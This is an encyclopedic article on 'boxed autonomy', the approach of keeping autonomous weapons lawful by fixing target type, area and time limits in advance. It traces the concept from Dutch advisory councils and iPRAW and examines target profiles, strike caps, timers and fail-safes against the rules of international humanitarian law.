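# Boxed autonomy: keeping an autonomous weapon lawful by fixing its limits in advance

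## Autonomous weapons and the rules on attack

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades, such as landmines and the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles. Boxed autonomy is one idea for keeping such weapons lawful under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, also known as the laws of war. People let the weapon attack by itself, but only within limits they have set in advance, mainly on the kind of target, the area and the time.

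### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by their function. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take the US Department of Defense's wording as the standard example: a weapon that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to apply force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, but also describes how the force is triggered. The weapon's sensors may measure heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon fires when the readings match a target profile, the pattern it treats as a target, such as the infrared signature of a type of tank.

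A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. An anti-vehicle mine qualifies, with weight as its crude target profile. Systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank also qualify, as do some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive on what they detect. The category excludes drones that steer themselves but leave the choice of target to a pilot, missiles that lock on to an object a person has already picked, and software that only recommends targets to headquarters staff.

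Lundgren and Wood complain that a definition this wide covers both a landmine and a missile-armed drone, and perhaps even a chatbot that picks out people online for propaganda. They still use it as a base, adding only that the system must be a machine and that a temporary fault does not disqualify it. The breadth causes little legal difficulty, because the rules on attack apply to both the mine and the drone.

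The United Kingdom's 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so the British government could say that it had no autonomous weapons and wanted none. This meant that it was discussing machines that did not exist, while others in the debate were discussing weapons already in service. The Ministry of Defence replaced the doctrine in 2022 with softer wording.

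In 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses these weapons in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), settled on a functional definition of lethal autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one. Under an earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon stays in the category even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, so a boxed weapon would still count as autonomous. The American definition may change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Department of Defense to update its directive on these weapons within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The department does not seem to have published a new version.

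### What the user does not know

A howitzer is an artillery gun that fires shells at targets several kilometres away. Its crew receives the coordinates of a particular building and fires at a particular time. The shell may miss, but a person chose both the building and the time.

A commander who launches a loitering munition against air-defence radars knows only what type of object it will strike, roughly where, and how long it will stay in the air. The munition will hit whichever radar its sensors detect first. That radar might be in an empty field or beside a block of flats, and the strike might come after five minutes or ninety.

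Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, attribute this gap to how the weapons are triggered. Because the surroundings partly trigger the force, people can make parts of the decision further ahead than with other weapons, and they will not necessarily know the exact target, place, time or circumstances. The ICRC goes further, saying that users do not choose the specific person or object that triggers a strike and probably will not know it beforehand. The gap is much wider for a munition that searches a district for an hour than for a ship's gun set to fire at incoming missiles on the open sea, where the crew has little to guess about.

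The gap can matter even over a few metres. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) recounts an investigation by The New York Times, which reported that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that its software then picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. If that account is right, the operators knew where the drone would strike and almost exactly when, and left only the choice of object to the software.

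### In, on and off the loop

Military writers often describe human control by a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, which is also called supervised autonomy. With the human off the loop (many writers say "out of the loop"), nobody intervenes between activation and strike. Under the functional definition, a weapon with a human on or off the loop is autonomous, and the US wording expressly includes supervised weapons. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor.

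The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful but imprecise, and as Outlook India points out, they are not agreed legal categories. "On the loop" can describe an operator with a clear picture and a full minute to react, or one with a warning light and half a second. Politics has made the terms even less clear. The US Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that this policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

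In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that foresees a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring. But when Bloomberg asked about the change, an official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg story carried by NDTV).

The "loop" vocabulary also covers only the person's role after activation, when the weapon is already searching, and leaves out whatever people decided before launch. Two weapons can both have the human off the loop even though one is allowed to strike only warships in a patch of open sea for twenty minutes and the other is allowed to strike any truck in a province for a week.

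### What the law requires of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but the core rules on attack also bind states outside the treaty as customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states. The howitzer can illustrate each rule.

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which is broader than the everyday meaning. A howitzer crew shelling troops who are about to overrun its position is carrying out an attack, and every rule below applies to it. Calling a weapon defensive therefore does not exempt its users from these rules. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation or only when something triggers the strike. The answer affects how far ahead a commander may make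 the legal judgement.

Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction. The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it meets both of two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a military radar contributes by its nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use if troops are sleeping there.

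So the howitzer crew may be free to shell the hotel on Monday night. If the troops leave on Tuesday and have no plans to return, shelling it again would be an attack on a civilian object. An attacker who is in doubt about a building that normally serves civilians must presume that it is civilian (Article 52(3)). People's status can change even faster. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting (Article 51(3)), and nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or lying wounded (Article 41).

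Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. A howitzer crew breaks this rule most plainly by firing into a town without aiming at a specific military objective. A crew that aims at one barracks in a crowded quarter also breaks it if the gun scatters shells over several streets at that range, because nobody can direct such fire at the barracks. The article also covers weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. If the shell carried an infectious agent, the crew could not control where the disease spread, even if they hit the barracks exactly.

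The ICRC distinguishes unlawful uses of this sort from weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which an army may not use anywhere. The infectious shell is one of these banned weapons, whereas the howitzer's fire was unlawful only because of the range and the crowded streets.

Even an attack on a lawful target can be illegal. Under the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b), an attack is prohibited if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the test is what commanders could reasonably expect when they attacked, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. There is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Shelling a single supply truck beside a market at noon would very probably be excessive. An ammunition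 depot in the same spot might justify some risk, and the expected harm would differ at three in the morning. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, such as deaths in a hospital after shells cut its power. Several states weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than shell by shell. The ICRC accepts this for concerted strikes, provided that the whole is a finite event with defined limits.

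Article 57 turns these prohibitions into things people must do, under the name of precautions in attack. Attackers must:

- take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects (57(1));
- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (57(2)(a)(i));
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it (57(2)(a)(ii));
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm (57(2)(a)(iii));
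- cancel or suspend the attack once it is clear that the target does not qualify as a military objective, or that civilian harm would be excessive (57(2)(b));
- give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it (57(2)(c));
- pick, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least (57(3)).

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the one that continues after the order to fire. Suppose an observer is watching the barracks while the howitzer shells it, and a school bus pulls up at the gate. The crew cannot call back a shell already in the air, but it must hold the next one if the harm to the children would be excessive.

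The last rule, Article 36, applies long before any battle. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a new howitzer shell, the state must establish how widely the shells scatter and what their fragments do to people, then decide whether troops could use them lawfully in the conditions the army expects. A modification that changes how the weapon works or what effects it has calls for another review, so fitting the shell with a new fuse could require one. Article 36 binds only the Protocol's parties, though the ICRC regards such reviews as critical for every state's armed forces.

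All these duties fall on people and on the states and armed groups they act for. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the US Department of Defense likewise places the duty to follow the law of war on the persons who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon. The weapon itself cannot break the law, any more than a howitzer can. As the ICRC insists, the decision to launch is always a human one, even though people sometimes speak of the weapon as making a "decision", and the humans remain accountable for whether the attack is lawful. Bruun and colleagues gathered 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities in 2022. All of them agreed that such weapons may assist human decisions to use force but not replace them, though they could not agree on how much of the work a person may leave to the machine.

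## What boxed autonomy means and where the term comes from

Two Dutch advisory bodies developed the idea of boxed autonomy in 2015, when they asked where human control lies if nobody can call a weapon back. A research panel funded by the German government gave the idea its name in 2018.

### The Dutch "wider loop"

In April 2015 the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence sent questions about autonomous weapons to two government advisory councils, the AIV for international affairs and the CAVV for international law. One question concerned "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 had promoted since 2013. It refers to a standard for how much human influence law or ethics requires over an attack, but governments and scholars still disagree about what the standard includes. The councils replied that October with *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need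 for Meaningful Human Control* (2015).

The councils distinguished two loops. In the narrow loop, the weapon selects a target and strikes it. The wider loop is the whole targeting process. In NATO's version, officers set objectives, develop and rank targets, compare the available weapons, commit forces, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the result. Before a munition starts searching for radars, people have already decided that radars are worth striking, that this munition suits the job and that it may search this stretch of coast. A human who is out of the narrow loop can therefore still play what the councils called a "crucial role" in the wider one.

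The councils named three restrictions that people place on such a weapon: the type of target, the length of the deployment and the size of the area. These later became the three sides of the box. On this view the weapon decides nothing, because it only applies human rules to what its sensors pick up. A commander still decides to use force, but does so when deploying and activating the weapon rather than just before it fires. That commander must know how likely the weapon is to misread a signal, and in which conditions its behaviour becomes uncertain. The councils also treated control as a matter of degree, with people having more of it when the weapon's task is narrow, its surroundings change little, its deployment is short and it cannot move far.

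The argument depends partly on the councils' unusual definition, which counted a weapon as autonomous only if no human could stop the attack after launch. This excluded the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that protects frigates against missiles under an operator's supervision, although it is autonomous under the functional definition now common in Geneva. With supervised weapons excluded, the councils could look for human control only in the planning of an attack.

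In 2019 the ICRC objected that the "wider loop" concept did not adequately capture the human control that humanitarian law requires. Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who works on the ethics of robotics, cite that objection in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) and themselves call the Dutch approach "overly permissive". At that point their only name for the policy was the Dutch or "wider loop" approach.

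### How iPRAW named the box

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) began work in March 2017. The German Foreign Office paid for it, and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a research institute in Berlin, coordinated it. Its members came from several countries and included robotics engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel. The panel advised the diplomats in Geneva through a series of short reports whose titles began with "Focus on".

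On 9 April 2018, the panel presented the third of these reports at a side event during a meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) records what the speakers said (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems). Marcel Dickow of SWP argued that to control a weapon, a person must understand both its state and its surroundings, and must be able to intervene. Engineers can build some of this control into the machine, for example through a good interface. Dickow called this control by design. The rest, control in use, depends on the procedures users follow.

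Dickow then laid out a range of arrangements. At the top, the operator frequently updates their understanding of the situation and must act before any attack begins. At the bottom, the operator has no immediate understanding of the situation and no immediate way to intervene.

Dickow's SWP colleague Anja Dahlmann called the bottom of the range "boxed autonomy", in which people gather all the information and put all the safeguards in place before the mission. If the machine detects a problem during the mission, it follows a failure mode that people chose in advance. A munition that loses its navigation signal, for instance, might ditch in the sea instead of continuing its search.

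Dahlmann's description, as Digital Watch records it, covers what the human lacks during the attack and what must therefore happen earlier. It contains no borders or time limits, and it does not seem to have been a recommendation. iPRAW's *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (2018), which the panel presented that day, concluded that the operator needs enough control for the attack to reflect the operator's intention, so that somebody is legally and ethically answerable for it. In *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems*, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) called human control indispensable. They accepted that a machine might be able to apply humanitarian rules in some simply structured settings with no people present. But they thought that others generalised too readily from such cases, and warned that a change in the environment or in the enemy's tactics could make the assumption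 false.

The limits in time and space appeared in 2019, when iPRAW used "boxed autonomy" for such constraints on a weapon in a statement to the Group of Governmental Experts. The statement cautioned that these constraints do not make the weapon itself any more predictable. That August, iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) described the box as predefined parameters, "a fixed time period and geographical borders". Amoroso and Tamburrini, who quote the passage, read "parameters" as those of the target. On that reading, the box sets limits on target, time and space, as the Dutch councils' list does.

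The panel's statement also compared two weapons that select and attack targets without human help. One shoots down incoming munitions. The other also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision might be enough for the first weapon. Before the second fires back, a person has to understand what is at the source, such as a rocket launcher in a field or in a school playground, and make a legal judgement about it. Two weapons with the same autonomous function, and even the same borders and time limit, can therefore need very different amounts of human control.

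### Boxed, denied and supervised autonomy

The Dutch idea and the German label came together in a review article for robotics researchers. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, dropped the phrase "wider loop", took over iPRAW's term and cited the Dutch councils among its sources. They presented boxed autonomy as one of three "uniform" policies, each of which would apply a single rule to every weapon and every use:

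- Under boxed autonomy, an operator or commander confines the weapon at the planning and activation stages, and it selects and attacks targets by itself within those limits.
- Under denied autonomy, no weapon may select and attack targets by itself.
- Under supervised autonomy, every weapon that attacks by itself must have a human on the loop.

The two authors judge each policy by how well it serves the purposes of human control. Human control should stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, leave somebody legally responsible if an attack breaks the law, and ensure that a moral agent, which a machine is not, makes the decisions about people's lives and property.

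Denied autonomy meets all three demands, but it would outlaw the guns and interceptors that protect ships and bases from missiles. These weapons do a few fixed things in predictable surroundings with very little risk to civilians, and armed forces have long used them without much objection. Supervised autonomy would permit them, but the supervisor has less time to react as weapons become faster and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A person whose only power is to overrule the machine is especially likely to let it proceed.

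Boxed autonomy is best suited to deliberate targeting, where the attacker knows and has located the objectives before the mission, such as a fixed radar station on a headland. It is much less suited to dynamic targeting, where forces find their objectives, or find them precisely, only during the mission. Nobody can plan in detail for a missile launcher that will drive out of a forest at some point in the afternoon, so the people who set the weapon's limits have to judge a strike whose place and circumstances they can only guess at.

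### Five levels of control

To compare these policies, Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale by Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons. They slightly altered Sharkey's levels 4 and 5. Human control shrinks as the numbers rise, as an attack on an enemy's radars can illustrate:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack. An officer studies reconnaissance pictures, picks a radar and fires at it.
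2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. The software marks six possible radars and the officer picks two.
3. A program selects the target, but a person must approve it before the attack. The software proposes one radar and waits for a yes.
4. A program selects and attacks the target under the eye of a person who can override it. The munition begins its dive unless the officer calls it off.
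5. A program selects the target and starts the attack on the basis of goals that people set at the planning or activation stage. The officer launches the munition and has no further part in the attack.

On this scale, supervised autonomy corresponds to level 4 and boxed autonomy to level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not give denied autonomy a number. It clearly allows levels 1 and 2, and presumably level 3, since the weapon cannot strike until somebody agrees. Amoroso and Tamburrini also have doubts about level 3, because an operator who only approves or rejects the machine's proposals is still exposed to automation bias.

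Boxed autonomy matches level 5 only approximately. Level 5 requires people to have defined the mission's goals, but a goal need not limit where or when the weapon operates. An order to destroy enemy radars wherever the munition finds them, for as long as its fuel lasts, would qualify for level 5 with only loose limits on place and time. The two authors plainly see that the size of the box matters, because they reject level 5 unless the limits on space and time are very strict.

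### A narrow sense and a wider one

In the narrow sense, boxed autonomy means that people fix the type of target, the area and the time, and that nobody watches the weapon afterwards. Many proposals for limiting autonomous weapons add other controls, and the word "box" can be widened to include them. The most useful catalogue of these additions comes from a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, which held a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 that Dahlmann attended. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the available controls into three kinds.

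| Kind of control | What it includes | Example: a munition that hunts ships' radars |
|---|---|---|
| On the weapon's parameters of use | Type of target and task, duration, area, size of the effects, deactivation and fail-safes | One model of naval radar, a square of sea 20 kilometres wide, 30 minutes, a small warhead |
| On the environment | Using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out during the operation | A patch of sea that the navy has checked for fishing boats and closed to traffic |
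| Through human–machine interaction | Supervising the weapon and intervening where necessary | An officer who follows the munition on a screen and can abort its dive |

All three sides of the narrow box belong in the first row. Area and duration could also count as limits on the environment, but Boulanin and colleagues treat them as settings of the weapon and reserve the second row for measures that change or select the surroundings. Confining a weapon to a patch of sea, for example, does not remove the fishing boats there. They argue that legal, ethical and military requirements together call for a combination of the three kinds of control, so in their view the narrow box would need support from the other two. The scheme was quickly taken up, and UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, described the three kinds of control as widely accepted practical limits on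 autonomous weapons.

The wider sense includes some weapons that Amoroso and Tamburrini would classify as supervised rather than boxed autonomy, such as a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, within a set range and under a sailor's supervision. Someone who defends "boxed" weapons may mean a gun like this or a munition that searches a coastline for hours with nobody watching, and the gun is much easier to justify.

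### Geofences, rules of engagement and bounded autonomy

A geofence is a virtual border that navigation software enforces, such as the one that keeps a hobby drone away from an airport. It can set one of the box's limits, the area, but it does not restrict what the weapon may attack or for how long. Even the limit on area may be incomplete, because a fence that governs only where a drone flies would not stop the drone from firing a missile at something outside.

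Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom armed forces may use force. They bind people, usually for a whole operation, whereas a box confines one weapon for one activation. The Dutch councils treated the adoption of these rules as one of several points at which humans decide about force, along with programming target categories and deciding to deploy the weapon. For example, the rules might forbid autonomous attacks within five kilometres of any town. An officer planning a launch would then have to draw a box that complies, and might have good reason to make it much smaller than the rules allow.

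Boxed autonomy is different from "bounded autonomy", a term that researchers who study how people work with machines use for the limits of a machine's competence. Those limits exist whether or not anybody has planned for them. For example, a self-driving car may perform well on a quiet test route and then misinterpret an ordinary street. People choose the limits of a box, and they would be wise to set them well within what the weapon can handle.

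### A mine, a missile and a loitering munition

A modern sea mine lies on the seabed and explodes when the noise, magnetic field or pressure of a passing ship matches its target profile. Like a landmine, it counts as autonomous. The profile limits the type of target, though often crudely, and the mine's fixed position limits the area. A mine that stays live until somebody sweeps it has no time limit, so it fails the narrow definition, but it meets the definition if the navy sets it to disarm itself after ten days. Dahlmann's 2018 description also requires a planned response to faults that the machine itself detects. A simple mine has no such response, though one that shuts down when its battery runs low has at least a primitive version.

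Only some homing weapons are autonomous. A missile that a pilot has locked on to a particular tank is not, so there is no target selection to limit in advance. The German acoustic torpedo of the Second World War, which opens the Dutch councils' history of these weapons, is harder to classify. It ran for 400 metres, switched on its microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Against a lone freighter the submarine's captain had effectively chosen the target, but in a convoy the torpedo might follow a different ship. The Brimstone anti-tank missile is more autonomous, because it can find targets out of sight of the aircraft that launched it. The Dutch councils placed it close to the weapons that leave humans out of the loop altogether.

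Such a missile's flight may last only a minute or two, but that limit comes from its fuel supply, not from a decision by the pilot. It seems more sensible to count a physical limit only when the people launching the weapon know about it and rely on it in deciding to attack. If every physical limit counted, all weapons would be boxed, since none of them can fly for ever. A pilot who fires because the missile cannot reach the village beyond the ridge, for example, is relying on its range as a limit.

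The loitering munition is the clearest case of boxed autonomy. The Israeli Harpy searches an area its users designate, for a period they set, and dives on radars that meet programmed criteria. It therefore has all three limits of the box, on area, time and target, but nobody watches it as it operates. According to the Dutch councils, its users cannot stop the attack after activation. A Harpy meets the definition whether it searches an empty strip of coast for twenty minutes or circles over a port city for hours.

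## Limits on the weapon: targets, force and fail-safes

The protection a box gives depends on how people set each of its limits. Several limits apply to the weapon itself: what it may strike, how many times, with how much explosive, where and for how long, what it does when something goes wrong, and whether its software may change. Each helps the user obey a particular rule on attack but leaves something the user has to find out by other means.

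### Target profiles

A howitzer crew applies force to a place at a time. An autonomous weapon applies force to a kind of thing, so somebody has to describe that thing in terms the weapon's sensors can measure. Richard Moyes of Article 36 (2019), in *Target Profiles*, starts from this difference. (Article 36 here is the campaign group, not the treaty rule.)

The law permits attacks on military objectives, but no sensor can measure whether something is a military objective. Engineers therefore choose a measurable profile that usually goes with one and use it as a stand-in for the legal category. For mines, the match can be poor. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, which includes farmers and goats as well as soldiers. An anti-vehicle mine may need 150 kilograms, but in 2001 sports scientists at Loughborough University, in research for the British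 group Landmine Action, found that a skipping child can easily press down with more force than that.

Designers can tighten a profile, but the weapon can then be used against fewer targets. A profile built on the sound of one particular enemy ship will match almost nothing else, but the weapon is useful only against that ship and may miss it if the sound changes. A profile built on the heat of vehicle engines will match every tank and every bus. The danger of such a broad profile depends on what else is nearby. Suppose a munition dives on the first hot engine it detects, in an area with four tanks and sixteen civilian lorries. If it is equally likely to come across any of them first, it will hit a tank one time in five. If the lorries are gone, it will hit a tank every time.

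A good profile serves the principle of distinction and helps verify the target. Moyes argues that, for it to do so, commanders need to know everything that matches it, including the things they do not want to hit. If testers try an engine-heat profile only on armoured vehicles, they mislead commanders by telling them that the weapon attacks armoured vehicles. Even a perfect match does not establish the second half of the legal test, that destroying the object would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank displayed outside a museum, for example, would match a profile based on shape, but destroying it would normally offer no such advantage.

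Some engineers and diplomats have suggested adding profiles of things the weapon must not hit, so that it holds its fire when it detects an ambulance, for instance. Moyes is wary of this. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian, but with a list of protected signatures, civilians would in effect have to identify themselves to the machine. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and mud can cover a red cross. Commanders might also come to rely on the profiles and launch in places they would otherwise avoid. It seems sensible to fit such a profile where it works, but to estimate civilian harm as if it were absent.

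### Missiles, lorries and people

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC suggested limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature. An incoming missile is the clearest case. It has no civilian version and no crew who might surrender, and its military status cannot change between the weapon's activation and the strike. If the sensors classify it correctly, it is a lawful target every time, so people can make that legal judgment months in advance.

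Tanks and military radars also belong in this class, but they fit it less well. Their legal status is fairly stable, but other things may share their signatures. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Nathan Wood, who defends the lawfulness of many autonomous weapons, accepts that radar-homing missiles may strike civilian radars. Some anti-tank weapons search for particular sounds or ground vibrations, which farm or building machinery may also produce. A tank's crew may also climb out to surrender.

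Lorries and buildings become military objectives through their use, which sensors may be unable to detect. Both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, mount assaults and evacuate the wounded. From above, a van full of shells can look identical to a van full of casualties. Someone has to establish from other intelligence how the vehicle is being used, and that use must not change before the strike. This may be possible for an hour on a road that only the enemy's army can reach, but it is much harder on an ordinary road. Moyes proposes prohibiting such weapons wherever civilian and military objects that match the target profile are mixed together, or else requiring the user to keep civilians out.

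Target profiles suit people least, because a person's legal status can change in a moment while what a sensor measures stays the same. Soldiers who surrender or collapse from a wound still wear the uniform, which is what a camera recognises most easily. Civilians who carry supplies to a combat unit may count as taking a direct part in the fighting, though they look like any other civilians. Maya Brehm (2019), in *Targeting People*, a second paper for Article 36, doubts that software can capture these categories. In Brehm's view, detecting a firearm, even together with data on clothing, gestures and location, would not be enough to treat its holder as a lawful target. Brehm and Moyes also object to reducing people to data points in order to kill them, a problem that better sensors would not solve. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit weapons that target people directly.

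Wood replies that the law regulates the uses of weapons, and that some boxed attacks on people would be lawful. In wars between regular armies, soldiers wear uniforms that software can already recognise. The law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and the accepted signs, such as raised hands or a white flag, are meant to be easy to see. It also protects wounded people whom the attacker should recognise as out of the fight. A pilot strafing a trench often cannot tell who is wounded, but nobody concludes that strafing is always illegal. Where fighters wear no uniform, a cautiously designed program could treat everyone as a civilian until they fire.

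Wood gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten of the staff are civilians. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood supposes that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths, so the bomb would be proportionate. But an attacker must also choose the means that minimises civilian harm, so Wood concludes that using the bomb instead of the drone would be illegal.

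This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that no autonomous attack on people could be lawful. It helps less outside that building, because Wood has chosen the figures, nearly everyone inside is a soldier, and the attacker knows roughly how many are not. In a market street, a drone that confuses brooms with rifles could easily kill more civilians than fighters. The comparison with the pilot is also weaker than it looks, because a small drone flies close enough for a person watching its camera to notice many wounds. An army that could have provided such a person will find it hard to argue that nobody could have recognised the wounded.

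Another way to box attacks on people is to use the weapon where there are no civilians. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) describes this argument as applied to robotic sentry guns, which detect people by heat and motion and so cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Some lawyers thought that a sentry gun could lawfully fire by itself in a place like the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Brehm, who links such clearances to boxed autonomy, calls them a "work-around" and fears that anyone found inside the zone will have to prove that they are not a target. Emptying the zone of civilians also does not protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. One South Korean model, the SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise raised arms, but that would not protect a soldier who is unconscious.

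The maker of another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, designed it to fire without human help, but added safeguards after prospective customers worried about mistakes. By 2017, according to the maker, every user had set it to require a person's approval before firing. On legal grounds, Boulanin and colleagues were similarly cautious about weapons aimed at people, which they thought would probably need supervision or direct human control in all circumstances. For weapons aimed at objects, they accepted that a narrow box, with tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings, might sometimes be enough without a supervisor.

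### How many strikes, and how large

Even a good target profile becomes risky if the weapon is allowed to strike often enough. If each strike has a one-in-twenty chance of hitting the wrong thing, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten strikes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage that a bad profile can do before anybody notices. It also supports the rule of proportionality, because a weapon that moves from one objective to the next for hours relies on a single human judgement for many attacks. Moyes proposes no maximum, because any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but would require commanders to set a number that lets them meet their legal duties. A cap cannot make the first strike correct, so a munition that destroys itself on impact, and can therefore strike only once, has to be constrained by the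 other limits.

The size of the explosion matters more for an autonomous weapon than for a howitzer, because the user has to consider the surroundings of every place the weapon might strike. A smaller warhead makes this easier. If its fragments are dangerous out to 50 metres instead of 100, the area at risk around each strike is a quarter as large. A smaller warhead also helps the user meet the duty to minimise civilian harm and comply with the rule against weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit. It does not protect the driver of a civilian lorry that matches the target profile, and if it is too small to destroy the target, the commander may send another weapon.

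Tank defences against anti-tank missiles show that a weapon's force can be a problem even when its target profile is nearly perfect. These systems detect an incoming missile or rocket by its speed and path and fire something at it, often an explosive charge. The target is always hostile, but the explosions could hurt civilians and friendly troops near the tank. This is partly why the US military, which pioneered the technology, had not formally fielded it when SIPRI surveyed such systems in 2017.

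### Timers, borders and lost contact

A weapon's endurance is how long it can keep operating. Fuel or battery life sets an outer limit, and designers can add a timer that ends the search earlier. When the time runs out, the weapon may destroy itself, switch off its fuse or fly to a safe place. A weapon that destroys itself leaves no live munition behind, but it explodes wherever it happens to be. Switching off the fuse avoids this explosion, though somebody may later find a casing full of explosive. The law already requires such mechanisms on some mines.

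The legally relevant period is the time in which the weapon can attack, which may be much shorter than its flight. A munition might take forty minutes to reach its area and then search for only five. The timer keeps the user's information from becoming too old, so the checks made before launch still have some value when the weapon strikes. But a bus can enter the area in the second minute of the search, and if the timer fails, the weapon stays active when everybody believes it is safe.

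Navigation limits confine the weapon's search to a set area. Boulanin and colleagues point out that users can also program a no-strike list of places inside that area, such as schools and hospitals. These limits help the user direct the attack at a specific military objective and respect places with special protection. However, the list will not include a clinic that opened after it was last updated. Both limits also work only if the weapon measures its own position correctly. An enemy who jams or falsifies its satellite signals may send it outside the permitted area without triggering an alarm, unless it has a second way of navigating and a rule for what to do when the two disagree.

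The next setting is what the weapon does when it develops a fault or loses contact with its operator. This affects the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, because nobody can do either once the link is down. Israel's Trophy, one of the tank defences described above, reportedly shuts down if it is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle and the link to the operator fails. Some newer weapons continue the attack instead. For example, the Ukrainian company TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile" module that lets a drone complete its attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes such autonomy as a fail-safe that ensures the mission can still succeed. Engineers normally use "fail-safe" for a design in which a failure leaves the machine harmless, so a buyer should ask which meaning the seller intends.

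The newer design has a military reason, which is that an enemy can use a jammer to defeat a weapon that stops whenever it loses contact. Because the enemy chooses when the link fails, the box has to be good enough from the first second for a weapon that nobody can recall. A fault response also works only for faults that the machine can detect. It would not stop an anti-tank munition from diving on a combine harvester that matches its target profile, because every component would be working properly.

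### Frozen and learning software

All these limits depend on the weapon behaving in the field as it did when lawyers and engineers examined it. This is easy to arrange for simple weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) reported that existing autonomous weapons generally used rule-based software, in which programmers write out the conditions for an attack. Machine-learning software derives its conditions from examples. Such software is frozen if the learning ends before the legal review and troops use exactly the reviewed version. If it keeps learning in the field, the target profile may change between the review and the strike, or even during a mission.

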